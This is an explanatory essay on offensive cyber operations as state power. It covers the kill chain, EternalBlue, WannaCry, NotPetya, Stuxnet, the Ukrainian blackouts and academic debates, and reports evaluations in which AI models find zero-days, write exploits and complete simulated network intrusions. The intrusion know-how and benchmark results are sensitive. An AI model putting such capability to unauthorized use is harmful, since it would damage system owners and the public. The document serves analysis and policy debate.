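# AI cyber offense as a category of misuse and as a source of state power

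## What is offensive cyber capability, and who wants it?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into computer systems without their owners' permission and to copy, change or disable what is there. Intelligence agencies use it to collect secrets, armed forces use it to disrupt an enemy, and criminals use it to steal and extort. Security staff need many of the same skills, because attacking a network is a good way to test its defenses.

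*Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) called hacking "a well-established part of statecraft". At the time, people still did most of the difficult work, especially writing code to exploit newly found flaws. By 2026 AI models could write such code too, and their developers had begun to restrict them. Developers usually describe the danger as misuse, in which a criminal or other unauthorized person turns the model against the public. Governments want the same capability for their own agencies, as an instrument of national power.

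### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Experts have traditionally needed a good deal of time to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and most flaws never get that far. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (2026), attackers have exploited 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities.

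Software makers fix a vulnerability by issuing a patch, an update that users have to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Once a patch is released, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but machines without the update remain open to attack. According to Just Security, organizations have typically taken weeks to months to install patches. A hardened target is a system protected by current good security practice. Its operators install patches promptly, divide the network so that one breach does not expose all of it, and read their logs. A great many systems fall well short of this standard.

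Rob Joyce's conference talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016) is one of the few public accounts of how a state breaks into networks. At the time, Joyce headed Tailored Access Operations, the US National Security Agency (NSA) unit that breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* (Schneier, 2016) lists the six phases Joyce named. The intruders begin with reconnaissance, learning who matters at the target, how far the network extends and what connects to it. They then get into the network, which Joyce called initial exploitation. Next they establish persistence, making sure they can stay or return, and install tools. They move laterally, from the machine they landed on toward the machines they want. Finally, they collect the data and carry it out.

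Michael Sulmeyer, a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy, described the sequence in five stages on a 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, *Mythos and National Power*: reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, lateral movement and effect. His version omits the installation of tools, which is a minor change. The new final stage matters more because "effect" covers sabotage as well as data theft.

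Practitioners call such a sequence a kill chain. Buchanan and colleagues warn that the term makes operations look more linear than they are, since attackers merge or skip steps. The concept is still useful because each step gives the defender a chance to stop the intruder. An attacker who is brilliant at finding flaws but careless about staying hidden may get in and be caught before achieving anything.

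Joyce also said it was "not that common" for states to rely on zero-days in their operations, though many people assume they do, according to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). Against big corporate networks, patience and known but unpatched flaws were usually enough. NSA testers sometimes returned to a network after two years and found the problems from their first report still there.

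It is unclear how far to trust a spy agency's public advice. Schneier guessed that the NSA thought itself so sophisticated that better defenses would mostly slow down its rivals. Joyce was also talking about ordinary corporate networks, and hardened targets have fewer easy ways in. A few zero-days can still be very valuable, and at the time of the talk the NSA had been using one for years.

### Espionage and attack

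The word "cyberattack" commonly covers both espionage, which aims to take information without the owner noticing, and disruptive attacks, which aim to damage or stop something. The victim of a disruptive attack usually notices at once.

Manual and automated cyberattacks both go back to the 1980s. Buchanan and colleagues describe how, in 1986, an administrator at a computer laboratory in Berkeley found a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts. It led to an intruder in Hanover who had spent months working by hand through American research and military networks. German authorities charged him and four associates with espionage for passing documents to the Soviet KGB. About a year after the hunt for him, the Morris Worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours.

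Only the last stage differs between the two purposes. An intruder in a power company's network may be reading its files, or may be holding the access for a future war. Gaining quiet access to a rival's systems in peacetime for possible later use is called pre-positioning. The company that discovers the intruder often cannot tell which the intruder is doing, and the intruder's own government may not have decided yet.

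Ben Buchanan, lead author of the 2020 study and later a White House adviser on AI, thinks the quiet uses are more valuable. On ChinaTalk, he said that a state with a model able to find unknown vulnerabilities would probably want it for intelligence and pre-positioning, and would not want to "make a lot of noise". Buchanan advises Anthropic, which made the model under discussion, but he held this view of cyber operations long before the model existed.

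### EternalBlue

In 2016, the NSA was using a zero-day in the Microsoft Windows component that lets computers on a network share files. The agency's exploit for it, EternalBlue, let an attacker run code remotely on a vulnerable machine. The NSA used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

Former NSA employees described those years to the Washington Post in May 2017, in a story the Daily Herald ran as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One called the intelligence haul "unreal", and another said it was "like fishing with dynamite". Early versions crashed target computers so often that the tool got the nickname EternalBlueScreen, and operators then needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. They knew a leak could expose the US military,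 which also ran Windows.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Officials judged that the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value, and the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the exploits the patch blocked.

On May 12, ransomware called WannaCry began using it to spread. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and hit Britain's National Health Service badly. In 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, attributed WannaCry to a hacking team that worked for the North Korean government. No court had ruled on this allegation when the department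 published it.

NotPetya followed on June 27. It entered its first victims through the automatic update of a tax program that businesses all over Ukraine used, then spread, partly through EternalBlue, and reached computers outside the country. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, when, as Fortune (2018) reported, the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history". In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya and other operations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection With Worldwide Deployment* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the computers it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week. Buchanan estimates that the worldwide damage was probably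 more than $10 billion.

EternalBlue no longer relied on a zero-day by the time WannaCry and NotPetya used it. The patch had been out for two months when WannaCry appeared and for more than three months when NotPetya did. The exploit had been valuable to the NSA because nobody else knew of the flaw, but it still worked for the later attackers because enough people had not updated their computers.

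Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed both slow patching and the governments that stockpile vulnerabilities. His *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and asked governments to report flaws to the companies that could fix them. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Unlike a stolen missile, a stolen exploit stops working on every machine that installs the patch, but it can also be copied and shared worldwide while the original owner still has it.

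### Misuse and power

The EternalBlue exploit did the same thing to a Windows machine whoever ran it. The US government regarded it as lawful intelligence work when an NSA operator ran the exploit with a supervisor's approval, though the machine's owner would presumably have considered it a break-in. The government brought criminal charges after North Korean programmers built the same exploit into WannaCry.

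Misuse is harmful use that the developer or the law does not authorize, so whether an act counts as misuse depends on who is acting and what permission they have. AI companies use the word this way. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that without safeguards the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. It offers the same abilities, with fewer safeguards, to organizations it has vetted.

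Power depends on what the holder can learn, prevent or compel. Sulmeyer described a defense official's job as bringing "options to the senior-most decision makers", and said that a model like Anthropic's offers new options and a way to scale them up. Power also depends on how many others have the same capability, but not on whether its use is permitted. If only one side has the offensive tool and the defenders do not know about the flaw, Sulmeyer said, "it's pretty open season". That advantage shrinks as rivals acquire the capability or defenders install patches.

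A state's cyber operations can be misuse as well as a source of power, so the actors can't be sorted with criminals under misuse and states under power. The complaint over WannaCry alleges that the same North Korean team also stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and the US Treasury Secretary described such operations as a way for the regime to raise money in violation of sanctions. Such a theft is both bank robbery and a way for a state to get around pressure from other states. By contrast, the NSA's use of EternalBlue brought a large gain in power, and the government that authorized it did not consider it misuse at all. A rule against misuse restrains an agency like that only if whoever writes the rule refuses it permission.

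### Thresholds and withholding

AI developers publish policies, called safety frameworks, that set out which model abilities are dangerous and what the company must do when they appear. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

Much of the discussion of thresholds is about uplift, which is how much more a given actor can do with a model than without it. The Shadow Brokers' leak, which predates such models, is a useful comparison. If the group had published only a description of the flaw, building a tool from it would have taken time and talent. Instead, they published finished exploits, which even a novice could use. The exploits gave novices enormous uplift but gave the NSA none, because it already had them. Unlike the leaked exploits, a model can also help experts, by finding flaws the agency has missed or by doing the work of many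 more operators. Evaluators therefore cannot infer how much a model helps an intelligence service from how much it helps beginners.

One option for a developer that decides a model is too capable to release freely is to withhold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer can still sell the public access to the model through its own servers. If it releases the weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor keep its safeguards in place.

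A developer can also withhold a model from the public entirely. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organizations.

A developer can also release the model to everyone and withhold only the version without cyber safeguards. By late 2026 this had become the usual arrangement. Anthropic adopted it on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic passed users' requests for help with cybersecurity tasks to a different model, Opus 4.8. The company released the same model as Fable 5, without some of the safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

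The pair that followed in November kept this design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two "are the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, but an organization that wants Mythos for security work must apply through a verification program. Both models cost the same.

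## What power has hacking given states?

How much a state could gain from a model like Mythos depends partly on what states have achieved by hacking without one. They have stolen secrets and money on a very large scale. They have also cut off electricity and broken machinery, though these attacks usually took a great deal of work and had brief effects. Scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether hacking changes who holds power, often because they have different uses of hacking in mind.

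### Secrets, money and access

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the US government links to Chinese intelligence. The group broke into American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine US telecom victims, and in August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American companies and 80 countries. The hackers copied records of who had called whom, listened to the calls of a small number of political figures, and got into the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A spy agency could learn from those systems which of its own people the FBI was watching.

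Investigators can estimate how much the hackers took, but only the Chinese government knows what it did with the material. In nearly every case of espionage, including the NSA's years of using EternalBlue, outsiders mostly have to guess how much the state benefited, even when the theft is well documented.

The money states gain from hacking is easier to measure than their other gains. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. Roughly $1.5 billion of that came from a single theft in February from the exchange Bybit. The regime can't spend all of it, because launderers keep a share and some exchanges freeze stolen coins. Still, in 2024 a United Nations panel reported one member government's estimate that hacking brings in about half of North Korea's foreign currency. That income gives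 a poor country under heavy sanctions much more freedom to buy things.

Volt Typhoon, another group that the US government attributes to China, has stolen comparatively little. In February 2024 US agencies said that it had maintained access to some American networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications companies, many of which held little information of intelligence value. The agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning itself so that China could disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The hackers mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, which made them hard to notice and is consistent with Joyce's remark that states seldom need zero-days.

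As far as the public knows, Volt Typhoon has not turned anything off. Its access gives China the option to try, but the attempt might fail, and defenders can remove the option by finding the intruders. China publicly denies involvement, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that American delegates at a private meeting in Geneva understood remarks by Chinese officials as linking the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. If the delegates were right, China got some use out of the access as a warning after the Americans had found it. US policy on Taiwan did not visibly change as a result.

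### Sabotage

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. Journalists have traced it to a joint American and Israeli operation. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush reportedly disliked both of his options, supporting an Israeli airstrike or continuing to negotiate, and asked for a third.

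The plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, tubes that spin at very high speed. Its control systems had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the software in on a removable drive without knowing it. Stuxnet then changed the settings of the devices that control the motors' speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the better understood of its two attack routines. For 15 minutes, the software raised the speed from the normal 1,064 hertz toward 1,410 hertz, at which the rotor would probably fly apart. About 27 days later, it slowed the motors toward 2 hertz for 50 minutes, and after another pause the cycle began again. Meanwhile, the operators saw old readings that looked normal, and Aanonsen writes that the plant's managers blamed human error.

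Albright and colleagues used inspection data from the International Atomic Energy Agency to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. They weren't certain that Stuxnet was responsible. Iran's centrifuges broke at a rate of up to 10 percent a year anyway, and nobody had confirmed that the plant used the kinds of speed controller the software was designed to target. Iran's output of enriched uranium also rose in those months, though it stayed far below what the machines could theoretically produce.

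The setback from Stuxnet did not last. According to Cato Institute figures, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so the growth doesn't prove that the operation failed. If the operation was partly meant to keep Israel from bombing, it may also have achieved more than the centrifuge count suggests, but it is hard to know how much it contributed to Israeli restraint. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

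The two blackouts in Ukraine are better documented, because Ukrainian investigators could examine the victims' machines and discuss their findings. Maschmeyer reconstructed both in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) from forensic reports and interviews in Kyiv. The attackers were Sandworm, a team from Russian military intelligence. In May 2014 they emailed employees of Ukrainian power companies an infected attachment about the country's railways, and someone opened it. The hackers took another five months to reach the control systems and fourteen more to learn how to operate them.

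On December 23, 2015, hackers disconnected about thirty substations in Ukraine, flooded the power companies' phone lines with calls, and later wiped computers to slow the repairs. About 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours. Staff restored it by switching the equipment to manual control. The outage affected less than 1 percent of the population and about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily electricity use, and Maschmeyer found no local newspaper or website that made it the top story.

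A year later Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv. The first blackout had been "totally manual", as Buchanan put it on ChinaTalk, but this time the attackers automated it. Their new software could in theory have switched off the relays that protect the grid's machinery, which might have caused lasting damage and days without power. But the hackers had missed that the industrial controllers read network addresses in reverse order, so some of their commands were gibberish. The outage lasted 75 minutes, in the middle of the night, when most businesses were closed.

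### Hacking in wartime

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, Russian hackers erased the software on tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukrainian forces were among the customers. In Germany, the attack also cut off an operator's remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines.

Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first said the Viasat hack caused a huge loss of communications. He later explained that the military had mainly used landlines, with the satellite link as a backup. Sulmeyer called the hack the war's opening shot "in some sense", but said that it "wasn't really exploited and leveraged" by the Russians. These explanations could both be true, and the hack did not bring Russia the quick victory it wanted.

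The United States has had better results from combining hacking with force, although its officials are the main source for this. On January 3, 2026, American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. President Trump said "a certain expertise" had turned off most of the city's lights. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped open a path for American aircraft. Officials later told the New York Times that a cyberattack had cut the power and that most residents lost it for only minutes.

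When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, Caine again listed the two commands among the first to act, and said they had disrupted Iran's ability to see and communicate. Hackers probably took part in both operations, but how much they contributed is much less clear, because American forces were also jamming signals and dropping bombs. A power cut of a few minutes has little value by itself, but may help a helicopter crew a great deal if it comes at the right moment.

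### Can hacking decide a conflict?

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, predicted this pattern in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He argued that a state can use force to conquer, by taking and holding something, or to compel, by hurting an enemy until it gives in. Hackers can't occupy territory. They are also poorly placed to compel, because engineers can usually repair the damage quickly, and the victim gains nothing by changing its policy after the loss has occurred.

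States also have trouble using hacking to make threats. If a foreign power says it can shut down an American phone network, the Americans may think it is bluffing, and if it proves the claim, they will find the flaw and fix it. Gartzke calls cyber weapons "use and lose" capabilities and contrasts them with the stealth bomber, which remained dangerous after everyone knew it existed. Anonymity doesn't help a state that wants concessions, either, because the victim has to know whom to give in to.

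Gartzke concluded that hacking is useful in war when other forces exploit the brief confusion it causes, and that it therefore mostly benefits states that are already strong. He based this on the general theory of war and on historical analogies, such as Pearl Harbor and the German dive bombers of 1940. In 2013 there were few real cases to check it against. Caracas and Viasat fit the theory well. His argument about threats is weaker for a state with a steady supply of new exploits, which could reveal one as proof and keep the rest. Gartzke was also writing about war, and North Korea's thefts show that a weak state can gain a lot from hacking without compelling anyone.

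Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who had served in the US Navy, came to a similar view from a single case, Stuxnet. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), he pointed out that two strong states had used it against a weaker one, and he concluded that such operations can "marginally enhance the power of stronger over weaker actors". Many officials at the time took Stuxnet as proof that hacking would let the weak strike the strong.

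*A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters between Lindsay and the Oxford scholar Lucas Kello, gives some of Lindsay's reasons. The Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but left out what the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad had already spent on staff and equipment. Planning took years. The designers also kept the damage modest, presumably because a dramatic breakdown would have exposed the operation. And Iran was not a difficult opponent, since it had left default passwords in place and known flaws unpatched.

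Kello believed that hacking had widened the range of harm states can do each other between war and peace. Lindsay agreed that most hacking falls in that range, but argued that states use it for espionage, piracy and protest because it is not much good for conquest or coercion. Most of the cases above seem to support Lindsay, though Stuxnet is only one operation, and the governments behind it have kept most of the record secret.

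### The trilemma

Maschmeyer tried to explain why hacking often disappoints. He compares it with older forms of subversion, in which a spy infiltrates an organization and turns it against its owners. A hacker also depends on someone else's system and has to learn how it works while staying hidden.

Maschmeyer's trilemma concerns three things an attacker wants: speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces effects after it starts. Intensity is how much harm it does to each target and how many targets it hits. Control is the attacker's control over both the system and the resulting effects. Maschmeyer argues that improving one of these tends to worsen the other two. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they miss things. An operation that does more damage needs more preparation, which gives defenders more chances to discover it. Software that spreads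 by itself can reach a huge number of machines quickly, but its makers can't steer it.

He tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. In 2014 hackers had about two months to prepare an attack on the election commission. They knocked out its computers but overlooked its backups, and the commission was running again before the vote. The two blackouts took much longer to prepare and had a larger effect, but lasted only hours. NotPetya, which Sandworm built in about six months, was the only one of the five with a measurable effect on the balance of power. It cut Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by roughly 0.5 percent, but spread to 65 countries, hit Russian companies and led to American sanctions on Russia. For its successor, BadRabbit, Sandworm replaced automatic spreading with a fake software update that victims had to click on. BadRabbit took twelve months to prepare and reached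 about 200 targets, most of them in Russia.

Five operations by one country against another are a small sample, and some of the measurements are debatable. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for the second blackout, but that includes the 19 months spent preparing the first. Counting only the 12 months of new work, the more ambitious attack took less time. Hackers who have already learned how a power grid works don't have to start over, so experience may loosen the trade-off. The second blackout also failed because someone got the addresses wrong, not because of any fundamental limit.

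The study also leaves out espionage. Maschmeyer says in a footnote that he looked only at operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage something. His finding that most of them had negligible strategic value is therefore no evidence about Salt Typhoon.

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, accepted that the trade-offs are real but thought Maschmeyer had concluded too much from them. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, argued that the theory leaves out several important factors. One is that states so far "haven't been willing to play for higher stakes" (quoted in Aanonsen). A government that feared for its survival might accept collateral damage that Sandworm tried to avoid after NotPetya. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that urgency makes matters worse, because the more important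 and pressing the goal, the less able an attacker is to wait for the slow preparation that hacking requires.

The war in Ukraine has so far supported Maschmeyer's argument. Russia had every reason to attempt high-stakes operations in 2022, yet the host of ChinaTalk ranked hacking "pretty low" among the things that decide the fighting, and neither guest objected. But states can also pre-position, gaining access years before they urgently need it, and nobody has yet tested the use of such access at scale.

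### Small gains that add up

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that the skeptics are asking the wrong question. They think hacking matters because it lets a state take things without threatening anybody or needing the victim's agreement. The world's networks are connected, so rivals are in constant contact and always have something to exploit. Each theft is too small to provoke a war, but over years the thefts can move wealth and technology from one country to another.

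Harknett and Max Smeets, a scholar of military cyber forces, had already argued that hacking campaigns "can be pivotal in world affairs" without any use of violence, in a paper that Maschmeyer quotes and disputes. This view implies that a state should contest its rivals' operations constantly rather than wait for one big attack and then retaliate. US Cyber Command adopted a version of this approach, called persistent engagement, in 2018. Goldman worked there as a strategist and Harknett had been its scholar in residence, so the theory is partly an account of a policy by people who helped shape it.

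The best evidence for the theory of persistent engagement is Chinese theft of industrial secrets and North Korean theft of money. The North Korean case is convincing because the stolen money can be counted, and sanctions would hurt more without it. The Chinese case is harder to judge. Chinese companies have stolen designs, but they have also trained engineers, bought foreign firms and received enormous subsidies, so it is very hard to isolate the contribution of hacking. Lindsay made this objection in 2014, when he called espionage "only one of many other inputs" into a policy or an industrial result. Maschmeyer argues in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (2021) that persistent engagement rests on an exaggerated view of the threat.

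Buchanan's position falls between the two camps. He separates signaling, which tries to change how an opponent behaves, from shaping, which changes the situation the opponent is in. In a card game, he said on ChinaTalk, shaping means "stealing a card, stacking the deck", rather than making the other player play a hand differently. He thinks hacking is good at shaping and poor at signaling. He agrees with Gartzke about signaling, but he gives espionage, as a way of shaping, far more weight than Lindsay does. Buchanan bases this largely on the history of intelligence operations, where the known successes are a biased sample. The best operations may still be running, and nobody writes up the many that produced nothing useful.

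### What a state needs besides exploits

More than forty states have set up some kind of military cyber command, but only a handful have carried out significant operations. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets tries to explain this gap by listing five requirements for such operations: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization.

He puts people first. Besides gifted hackers, a cyber force needs developers, testers, system administrators, analysts who know the target, linguists and lawyers. Tools include the software that keeps an intruder hidden and in control after the exploit has worked. Infrastructure means the servers and accounts that operators use to run a campaign, as well as places to rehearse it. Organization covers everything from legal authority to whether the military and the intelligence agencies will share access.

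Most items on this list involve knowledge of the target, and the sabotage cases show how much work it takes to acquire. Sandworm spent fourteen months learning how to use the control systems after it had broken into them. Stuxnet's makers ran years of simulations, and according to Albright and colleagues they would have needed details of the Natanz equipment that international inspectors didn't have. That kind of knowledge is specific to one plant, so a zero-day broker can't sell it.

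Many governments can afford to buy an exploit, but building the rest of an offensive cyber program takes years of steady funding. New cyber commands struggle to recruit staff and to keep them from leaving for private companies. They also need practice, but governments hesitate to let inexperienced units run the operations that would give them experience. Allies are of limited help, since a state that shares an exploit risks losing the use of it.

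How a state organizes its hacking also affects what it gains. In *America's Private Sector Is Hacking for Godot* (2025), the Australian analyst Tom Uren contrasts the American and Chinese systems. US agencies choose a target first, then steal a small amount of information they know someone in government wants. Chinese hackers also run precise operations, but when a new flaw appears they often break in wherever they can and look for a customer afterward. Leaked files from the Chinese contractor i-SOON showed employees doing this. A group of 30 experts convened at Dartmouth regarded the difference as a gap in American capability. Uren doubts that the United States would benefit from large amounts of stolen data unless the agencies shared it widely outside the government.

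### How good the evidence is

There is very strong evidence that states can get intelligence by hacking, but only moderately strong evidence that this intelligence makes them more powerful, because the states that benefit keep the benefits secret. Still, the largest states have paid for these operations for decades, and it would be strange if they had all misjudged the value.

Revenue is the most clearly measured gain from hacking, but so far only North Korea has made hacking a major source of national income. Other states have less need to steal from cryptocurrency exchanges and more to lose by doing so.

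There is good evidence that states can pre-position themselves in a rival's infrastructure, but hardly any about what would happen if they used that access in a major war. Peacetime sabotage has worked a few times, with effects lasting from an hour to perhaps a year. Hacking seems useful in support of conventional forces when the military is already strong, although the most favorable accounts come from the government that did the hacking. The case for hacking as a means of coercion is the weakest, since none of the operations described here forced a government to give up something it wanted to keep.

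## How much of a state's hacking work can AI do?

Most of the state operations described so far took skilled people months or years. They had to find flaws, build exploits, move through networks, stay hidden, choose targets, maintain servers and accounts, and steal or break something. By late 2026, AI models could find flaws, exploit them and move through a network without help, sometimes for a few hundred dollars. There is much less evidence that they can stay hidden or cause physical damage.

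Nearly all the public evidence comes from tests in which a model works alone. These tests may understate what an intelligence agency could do with AI, since the agency's operators could correct the model when it got stuck. They may also overstate it, because nobody was defending the test networks.

### Finding flaws

Mythos Preview became famous for finding flaws in old software that people had checked many times. One had remained for 27 years in open-source code that much of the world relies on. Sulmeyer said on ChinaTalk that one of the original developers of some of this software fell silent when they talked.

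These discoveries don't show how much better the model was than earlier ones, because companies also began spending far more on the search. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to separate the two effects in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It counted the serious vulnerabilities on public record from 21 organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

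The software library curl allows a cleaner comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did notably better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model may be as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that its predecessors were already very good. It was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

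Those advantages would be very useful to an intelligence agency, whose experts would otherwise have to check each candidate flaw by hand. An agency also needs only a flaw in something its target uses, and most software has had far less scrutiny than curl.

Later models can do more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests that Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, used to evaluate GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. The Atomic Challenges test single skills, and CyScenarioBench tests whole operations with many stages. FrontierCyber gives the model a goal, such as running its own code on a device, which it has to reach on current commercial software or hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

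| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Irregular sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, so the labels are only a rough guide to what models find hard. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, and that result is more informative.

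Along the way, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One, in a widely used database system, could have let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. An intelligence agency with the same model could keep such flaws secret.

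### Building exploits

Mythos Preview made a clearer advance in turning known flaws into working exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead of it. Some people thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

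noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and 39 percent on a new version built from flaws of the previous three months. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the old ones during training. If it did, the 39 percent is the better guide for an agency that wants to exploit zero-days, because nobody has published anything about those.

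The model also scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a test that uses 898 software flaws. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of these flaws allow the kind of exploit the test demands, so the model may have managed about two thirds of what was possible. But the test switches off standard protections that a real attacker would face.

In one of Irregular's cases, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran code inside it. But the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting an ordinary user would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

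### Moving through a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. The attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, the first time any model had done so. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs, and AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to tell whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 performs better.

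AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, an industrial-equipment range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The paper also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

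The method has weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have timed themselves on those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was.

Both early ranges were undefended, and AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones, so AISI built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on protecting their systems, reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no planted route, and its builders followed many recommended practices, such as giving administrators a separate machine for their most sensitive work.

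AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An equipment fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

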